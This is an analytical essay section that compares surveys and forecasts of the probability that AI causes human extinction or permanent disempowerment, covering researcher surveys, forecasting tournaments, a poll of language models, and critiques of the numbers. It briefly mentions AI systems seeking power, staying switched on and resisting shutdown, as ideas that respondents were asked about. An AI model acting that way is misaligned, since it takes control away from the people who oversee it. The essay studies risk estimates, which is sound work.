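*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, invited everyone it could contact, and about 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. According to the group's *FAQ*, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. Both measures were meant to attract people with no particular interest in catastrophe.

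Each respondent got one of three versions of the question about extinction, chosen at random:

- **General version (1,321 people):** the chance that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5%.
- **Control version (661 people):** the probability that the same outcome results from humans being unable to control advanced AI. The median was 10%.
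- **Time-limited version (655 people):** the same as the general version, but within 100 years. The median was 5%.

The median answer was 5%, but answers varied widely. For the general version of the question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Julian Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of very high answers pulled it up.

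The median was 10% in the control version and 5% in the general version, even though losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. The difference is smaller than it looks, because 51% of people gave a probability of at least 10% in the control version, compared with 47% in the general version. People tend to choose round numbers, so this shift of four percentage points, which could easily be chance, was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

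Grace and colleagues also asked all respondents a broader question about humanity's long-run future. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

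Other answers give some support to scepticism about AI risk. In a question put to 671 people, 55% thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The only trait whose median answer was below an even chance was "take actions to attain power", which Carlsmith's argument depends on.

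The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey. A separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, had a median of 2%. Grace ran another round in 2024. In July 2025 she told AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results should be out soon. They do not seem to have appeared by December 2026, so the most recent large set of probabilities from AI researchers is three years old and predates all the incidents described in the previous section.

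### What researchers worry about most

A larger survey seems to point the other way. In summer 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. The team first published its findings in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) later gave a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

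O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask researchers for probabilities because they think these hide the uncertainty and variety of researchers' views. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 4.0% fell under alignment and control, and 3.4% under existential risk. Separately, 87% said that AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks.

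O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. They may be right, but a person's greatest worry is little evidence of how probable she thinks other outcomes are. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and is certain to flood the internet with lies could reasonably name the lies as her greatest worry.

The 2023 survey suggests that many researchers do think this way. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh of eleven for extreme concern. Yet the same group's median estimate for the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%. The London survey is good evidence that extinction isn't the main worry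 of most AI researchers, but it doesn't show whether they would put the risk at 5% or at one in a billion.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, tried to get more careful answers with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, first alone and then in teams. They wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good reasoning.

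FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to reward forecasters for accuracy, so on long-range questions it rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar explains in a summary written with FRI that it isn't known whether people who do well at this are also more accurate about the distant future.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

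| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median. But only 29 AI experts answered that question, so their median is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%. The superforecasters' interval is 0.10% to 0.75%.

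Individual forecasts differed far more than the two medians. The middle 90% of all participants' forecasts for extinction by 2100 ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, six of whom were superforecasters.

Both groups thought AI was much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill nearly everyone. Some participants in the tournament argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing something else, or that it would need to succeed only once.

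The superforecasters gave AI a low probability of causing extinction by 2100, but it was about five times the 0.074% they gave nuclear weapons. They still thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Did debate bring the two sides together?

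The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that superforecasters and experts would learn from each other, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the journal version of the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views and faced little risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

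The tournament also ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4 was released, and most kept their forecasts.

Doubts that powerful AI would arrive explain some of the superforecasters' low figures, but superforecasters remained far less worried than the experts even when both groups were asked to set those doubts aside. In a follow-up survey, FRI told participants to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. The median superforecaster then put extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225% among the same people in the tournament, while the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

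The apparent rise may also be partly due to the wording of the follow-up question. According to Hadshar, it was about human extinction and did not mention a cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it brought together 22 people, some sceptical of the danger and some concerned about it. The two sides remained about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Since the gap persisted, the disagreement probably doesn't come from one side having missed a fact that the other could supply.

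### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will follow the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and the public for three years, according to FRI's *Introducing LEAP*. The ninth round, in May and June 2026, included a question about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. FRI asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030, ranging from a slow scenario in which AI is only a capable assistant to a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

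In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 12% for nearly the same outcome, with no assumption about progress. The two panels contain different people, so the lower figures aren't evidence that experts have become less worried. But the estimates are similar enough to suggest that the earlier figure wasn't peculiar to one small group.

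*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, if things carry on as usual, 18 of the 24 each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within the next five years.

But this study used a much lower threshold for "catastrophe". According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, more than a million deaths would qualify, and so would a financial loss of over $100 billion. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage. FRI's threshold, the death of 10% of humanity, is about 800 times higher than a million deaths. The experts in this study may well think that extinction is very unlikely.

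The highest median comes from people who work on preventing such disasters. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, their mean was 34%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

This question wasn't limited to AI. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, but one explained that their probability came mostly from the wider effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future without today's kind of humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. It's also unsurprising that people who chose to spend their careers on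 a danger think it is large.

### Asking the machines

In November 2026, Kauk put the general version of the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He ran the question five times at each reasoning setting and averaged the results. The median across models was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. When the models had to choose a main cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI.

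Language models learn from text that people have written, including news about these surveys, so this result does not add 241 independent opinions to those of the worried researchers. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also train their models further to give acceptable answers, often by similar methods. Averaging the models' 10% with the researchers' 5% would count some of the same human opinions twice.

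A simple formula shows how much shared sources matter. Suppose that N answers are equally variable and that every pair has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging them then removes only as much random error as averaging this many independent answers:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation ρ were 0.5, the 241 models would count as about two independent answers. Nobody knows the real correlation, but even with the right value, the formula would overstate how informative the answers are, because it ignores any error that all the models share. For example, if the text they learned from exaggerates the risk, adding more models won't correct that.

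Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as mere repetition. Models that cost more to use, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Longer reasoning also raised the upper end of the range that models gave, though it barely changed their best estimate. Kauk mentions that capable models' answers might reflect information about their own abilities, but says his data don't show this. Researchers could test for repetition by training a model without any published estimates of the risk and seeing whether it still gives 10%.

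### Comparing like with like

The main results are easier to compare when the exact outcome stands next to each number.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (15% response rate for the whole survey) | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, same survey | The same, caused by loss of control | None | 10% |
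| 655 AI researchers, same survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 100 years | 5% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 272 AI experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or similar | Five years | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
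| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| 4,260 AI researchers, 2024 (7.6% response rate) | Greatest worry about AI | None | No probability; 3.4% named existential risk |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | 10% |

The difference between extinction and disempowerment may matter most. If AI systems permanently took control of the world but left a billion people alive, Grace's respondents could count that as the outcome they were asked about, but FRI's forecasters, who were asked about extinction, could not. One person at the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. So the researchers' 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% could both be reasonable estimates if most of the danger is that humans lose control without dying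 out.

Estimates also depend on the deadline. In FRI's follow-up survey, when superforecasters assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070, their median probability of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The general version of the 2023 question had no deadline, but its median was the same as the 100-year version's, so most researchers may have been thinking of this century anyway.

These differences can't explain all of the variation in estimates, because the superforecasters and the AI experts in the tournament answered the same question and their medians still differed by a factor of eight. The 2023 researchers' figure of 5% covers more outcomes than the 3% from the tournament's AI experts, so those two groups may roughly agree.

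The general 2023 question is the closest match because an AI catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment. The 1% in the running example covered only extinction, and it falls between the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates in the tournament.

### Where the one-in-a-million line falls

The lowest group median in the table is the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is 3,800 times Lewis's threshold of 1 in a million and 38 times Buffon's 1 in 10,000.

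The lowest figure for 2100 that FRI reports is a median extinction probability of 0.088%, or about 1 in 1,100, from the 16 superforecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring. This is still above both thresholds.

The answer can change over shorter periods. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to only those eight years would ignore AI, even while expecting a risk 3,800 times larger over the century. This is the slicing problem again, and judging the risk over the whole century avoids it.

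Even for the whole period to 2100, roughly one in eleven tournament participants put the probability of extinction from AI at about 1 in a million or less, counting those who answered zero. At least one in twenty of the researchers who answered the general question in 2023 said 0%, though some of them may have been rounding down a small number. Someone who shares their view and ignores probabilities below 1 in a million has no reason to rank AI above the stranger's promise.

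## How far can those survey numbers be trusted?

All these comparisons take people's answers at face value, but the team behind the persuasion tournament found that changing how they asked the question moved one group's typical answer from well above both thresholds to far below them.

### Two percent, or 1 in 30 million

Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample the probabilities of ten other events and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from AI was 1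 in 30 million.

The new figure is 600,000 times lower. With 8 billion lives at stake, a 2% chance means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

Two parts of the procedure for getting people to state a probability changed at once. One was the answer format. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but possible may have no number in mind. If she has to give a percentage, 1% or 2% sounds very low, because most percentages she sees in daily life are between 1 and 99. If she has to give odds, 1 in 50 sounds alarmingly high, and something like 1 in a million fits her feeling better.

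The other change was the list of examples. Someone who thinks AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than lightning is to kill her must answer below 1 in 300,000 to be consistent. She may not have realized this until she saw the list. The graduates were also answering for a second time, so some may have reconsidered.

The institute tried only odds with the examples, so it can't tell which change caused the drop. It would also have needed to try percentages with the examples and odds without them. Persoskie and Downs (2015) tested the two changes separately in three experiments on other unlikely hazards, reported in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*. The answer scale, such as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", strongly affected the size of people's estimates, and showing them comparison risks did not weaken this effect. But the comparisons tended to reduce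 gross overestimates of rare events. Either change could therefore have contributed to the drop in the graduates' estimates.

That experiment gives some reason to prefer the lower answers, but they have problems too. The graduates' median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is below the low end of Lewis's range for a "planet killer" asteroid alone (1 in 10 million per century). Some of the graduates may have just picked a number that sounded small in each format, first as a percentage and then as odds.

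### Do researchers who say 5% mean something tiny?

Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, addressed this worry in October 2025 in her answers to critics for AI Impacts. She argued that a researcher who really guessed 0.0001%, but felt he should enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how he would get to 5%. This is convincing if he has a figure in mind and rounds it, but less so if he has only a vague feeling and takes his figure from the scale. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median was 2%, not 0%.

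Grace also pointed out that many researchers gave answers as high as 10% or 50%. If 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what those answers mean. It would be strange if they were all trying to express minuscule probabilities. It would also be strange if many researchers truly thought the risk was above 10% but hardly any thought it was near 5%.

This seems her best argument, though it works better for the mean than for the median. In the general version of the 2023 question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If the other 53% all meant zero, the median would fall from 5% to zero. The mean would fall from 16.2% to no lower than 10.9%, because answers below 10% contributed at most 0.53 × 10 = 5.3 percentage points to it.

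The same arithmetic may explain part of the drop in the graduates' median. Suppose five of eleven people say 1%, one says 2% and five say 10%, so the median is 2%. Asked for odds instead, the lowest five say 1 in a billion and the middle person says 1 in 30 million. The median falls by a factor of 600,000, even though the other five still put the risk at 10%.

Grace also noted that, as far as she knew, researchers had observed this effect only once, and that it was extreme and surprising. Even if it turned out to be common, she added, someone would still have to show that the lower answers were more reliable. She is right about both, but the result is worth trying to repeat, and nobody seems to have published a repetition with AI researchers or superforecasters by December 2026. The problem was foreseeable, since *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022),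 written a few months before the tournament, called for answer options that let people express very small probabilities reliably, and for training exercises in judging probabilities below 1%.

Finally, Grace argued that if the lower numbers were what people really believed, those who thought more about AI risk would tend to give those numbers too, because they would eventually compare it with other rare events. But researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. People who expect a catastrophe have more reason to think about it, though, so we can't tell from this how more thought would change everyone else's estimates.

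The tournament's own forecasters gave better evidence that they could express small numbers. Their median probabilities for extinction from AI by 2030 were 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts, so the percentage format didn't limit them to answers between 1 and 99. They had also spent months on the questions, whereas many of the graduates had probably never considered them before. For both reasons, a change of format would probably affect the forecasters less.

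How much less matters a great deal. To bring a group's median below 1 in a million, the format would have to lower it by this much:

| Group | Median | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 3,800 times |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 30,000 times |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 50,000 times |

If the effect on all three groups were a hundredth as large as on the graduates, it would lower their medians by a factor of 6,000. The superforecasters' median would then fall below 1 in a million, while the other two would stay above that. An experiment with a few hundred AI researchers could settle this.

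Earlier estimates can influence experts' answers, as the answer format can. The institute gave tournament participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. An expert with no firm view might hesitate to give a number far from 5%.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 didn't take part. If the respondents were unusually worried, the 5% median would be too high for the whole field.

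Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints of this kind. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without giving any mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she rarely answers emails from strangers asking her for more work. She suspected that junior people and people eager to be heard were more likely to reply. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that has focused heavily on AI risk.

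Dietterich's case shows that some sceptics stay away, but Grace has evidence that few people left because of the questions themselves. Only about 15% of those who looked at any questions left without answering one, and they could see at most three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace also calculated that in a worst case, where the least worried 5% dropped out early and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the later question about extinction, the median would still have been 5%.

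People who never opened the survey could also have biased the results. The invitation didn't mention risk, but some researchers might have recognised the organisation or Grace's name. In 2022, she sent invitations under various combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment. In 2023, women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would have made the result too low.

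Her most persuasive evidence comes from people who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little" (at most, it had come up in conversation a few times), the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. These people are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because they feared AI. Only 10.3% of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs.

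This answers the charge that enthusiasts produced the 5%, but we still don't know what Dietterich and others like him would have said. A moderate difference in response rates could have raised the median. If researchers who would say 5% or more were a third of the field but twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up half the sample. The true median would then be lower than 5%, perhaps by a lot.

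No group of respondents is free of both selection bias and sensitivity to the answer format. The answers of people who had hardly thought about AI risk are the least likely to reflect selection, but the format probably affects them most, because these people had no settled view to report. Researchers who have thought about the question for years should have steadier opinions, but their interest may have drawn them to the survey.

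### What a self-selected sample looks like

A survey at Harvard University gives some idea of how large selection effects can be when nobody tries to prevent them. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. About 180 people came. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of the 89 who completed a survey both before and after the talk.

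The main question was nearly the same as the general version of the 2023 question. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was about 50%. The AI researchers' median had been 5% and their mean 16.2%.

Selection is the obvious explanation, since people who go to hear a talk with that title on a weekday evening are not typical. The survey also differed in ways that may have raised the answers. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges instead of filling in a blank. The lowest range was "under 5%", so people who put the risk at 4% and people who put it at one in a billion had to give the same answer. AI had also advanced a good deal since 2023.

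After an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the median rose to the 60–80% range. Newcomers were the most likely to change their answers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers running the survey. Still, newcomers' estimates rose by an average of 12 percentage points in an hour, so they can't have been firm.

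The tournament also had a selection problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Around half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who stayed may have been more interested in existential risk than their colleagues, which could explain some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

### Does knowing more make people more worried?

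We might still trust the more worried experts if they were worried because they knew more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether experts who knew the arguments better were more worried. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a leading AI conference, and analysed 111 responses.

Many of those surveyed didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on or gaining power. Carlsmith's argument relies on it. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

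Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (correlation −0.23).

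That correlation is weak. Its square is about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but being worried about AI could also lead people to read about the danger. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported his study, and they would strengthen the correlation even if knowledge changed nobody's mind.

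Field also gave each respondent a short text to read, either a warning about advanced AI or an ordinary news article about the technology. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to establish an effect. If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, the warnings would probably have shifted opinions more, though a single extract is a weak test.

The sceptics' unfamiliarity with the arguments makes their opinions less informative. If a researcher is confident that an AI system won't resist being switched off, but has never heard why it might, he hasn't considered the argument and rejected it. But the most worried respondents were somewhat less familiar with machine-learning concepts, so neither side is clearly better informed.

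### Who has forecast better so far?

Forecasters' track records may also help us decide whom to believe. By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

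| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts had considered the Olympiad result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but that treats the outcomes as independent. The same general advance in language models lay behind all of them, so the real figure is much lower. Still, the experts clearly did better on this subject.

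The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. Perhaps experts tend to expect their own field to advance quickly, which turned out to be correct for AI.

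Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Typical individuals in either group failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Combining forecasts helped considerably, as the median forecast was more accurate than most individual ones. Using the median rather than an average may be important, because Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found so many extreme errors in experts' forecasts that their average may never stabilize, however many experts are asked.

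None of this shows whose estimate of extinction risk is better. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their forecasts of long-term risk. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ consistently in their views.

A forecast of extinction from AI depends on the probability that very powerful AI arrives and the probability of extinction if it does. Surprising progress on benchmarks bears mostly on the first. In the follow-up survey that had forecasters assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose about fourfold but was still a sixth of the experts'. Results at mathematics contests can't close the remaining gap, because it concerns what powerful AI would do.

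The next large group of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One of them, also about AI progress, is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### Can anyone justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think these difficulties are too deep for better surveys to fix. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that if they announced an 80% probability of aliens landing within ten years, any sensible person would want to see their evidence. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only with similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of accurate forecasts, and that forecasters of extinction from AI have none of these.

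An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of crashing because many similar drivers have crashed before. Nobody has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often larger ones should occur. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. When they read the tournament forecasters' written reasons, they found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

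A good record wouldn't help much either, they argue, because ordinary scoring hardly punishes people who overestimate rare events. Imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let ε stand for the second forecaster's minimum of 0.01. Under logarithmic scoring, which rewards a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened:

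- Only a fraction ε of the questions have true probabilities below ε.
- On those questions, the cautious forecaster's average loss is of the order of ε.
- Over all questions, her average loss is therefore of the order of ε², or about 0.0001.

Chance variation in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting such a small difference takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

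Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating such risks. The two forecasters in their example answer different questions, very few of which are about rare events. A test devoted to rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is 1 in a million. She should expect about three to happen, but almost certainly none will. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 questions would be enough to cast serious doubt on her estimates.

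Such a test would show whether she overestimates the probability of ordinary rare events, such as a particular dam failing this year. Whether she also overestimates the probability of extinction from AI would remain a matter of judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of similar events therefore still holds, although their point about scoring is too strong.

They accept that a unique event can have a probability in principle. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about this (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes were among the doubters, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that much depends on what we choose to compare it with. Mellers and colleagues show that better forecasters, training and finer answer scales can make forecasts about unique geopolitical events more accurate. But people can learn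 from their mistakes in those forecasts because they find out within months or years whether a treaty was signed or a government fell, and extinction allows no such feedback.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. If they had to use any of the tournament's numbers, they would choose the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters do better than experts in a subject. The results published a year later weaken that reason, since the superforecasters and the experts in the tournament turned out to be about equally accurate.

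### Deciding without a reliable number

Grace agrees that researchers' guesses are probably not reliable forecasts. She replies that guessing is unavoidable, because anyone who decides how strictly to regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about what it will do.

A simple calculation shows what she means. Suppose that a safety measure costs as much as losing 1,000 lives and would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe that would otherwise kill 8 billion people. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above

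1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8 million

A government that compares costs and benefits in this way and rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 8 million, even if it never states a probability. It has no better evidence for a figure that low than a worried researcher has for 5%.

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar objection. The essay says restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. He thought policies should also work well if the risk turned out to be high.

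Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that a government needs more than a best guess. When it restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they could accept, and a number that nobody can explain is not such a reason. This standard is sensible for laws that limit people's freedom, but it doesn't apply to a person deciding where to give money or what to work on. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that forecasts may be useful for private decisions.

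We can use a survey to show that a risk is worth investigating or to estimate how large the risk is. Much of the dispute disappears once we separate these two uses.

Showing that a risk deserves attention takes much less accuracy. Grace says people used to assume that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax. The 2023 survey disproved that assumption, even if its sample wasn't representative. About 2,640 people answered one of the three versions of the extinction question, and at least half of them gave 5% or more. So even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have said zero, some 1,300 people who had recently published AI research put the risk at 5% or higher. Narayanan and Kapoor have little objection to using estimates merely to signal that some experts consider a risk significant, though they doubt numbers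 are needed for this.

The "1 in X" result undermines this use more than selection does, because it means many of those 1,300 people might not believe in a substantial risk at all. But that is hard to believe of everyone who wrote 20% or 50%, and the superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities, still gave 0.38%. Anyone who wants to treat the risk as below 1 in a million needs an argument and can't just assume that the experts agree.

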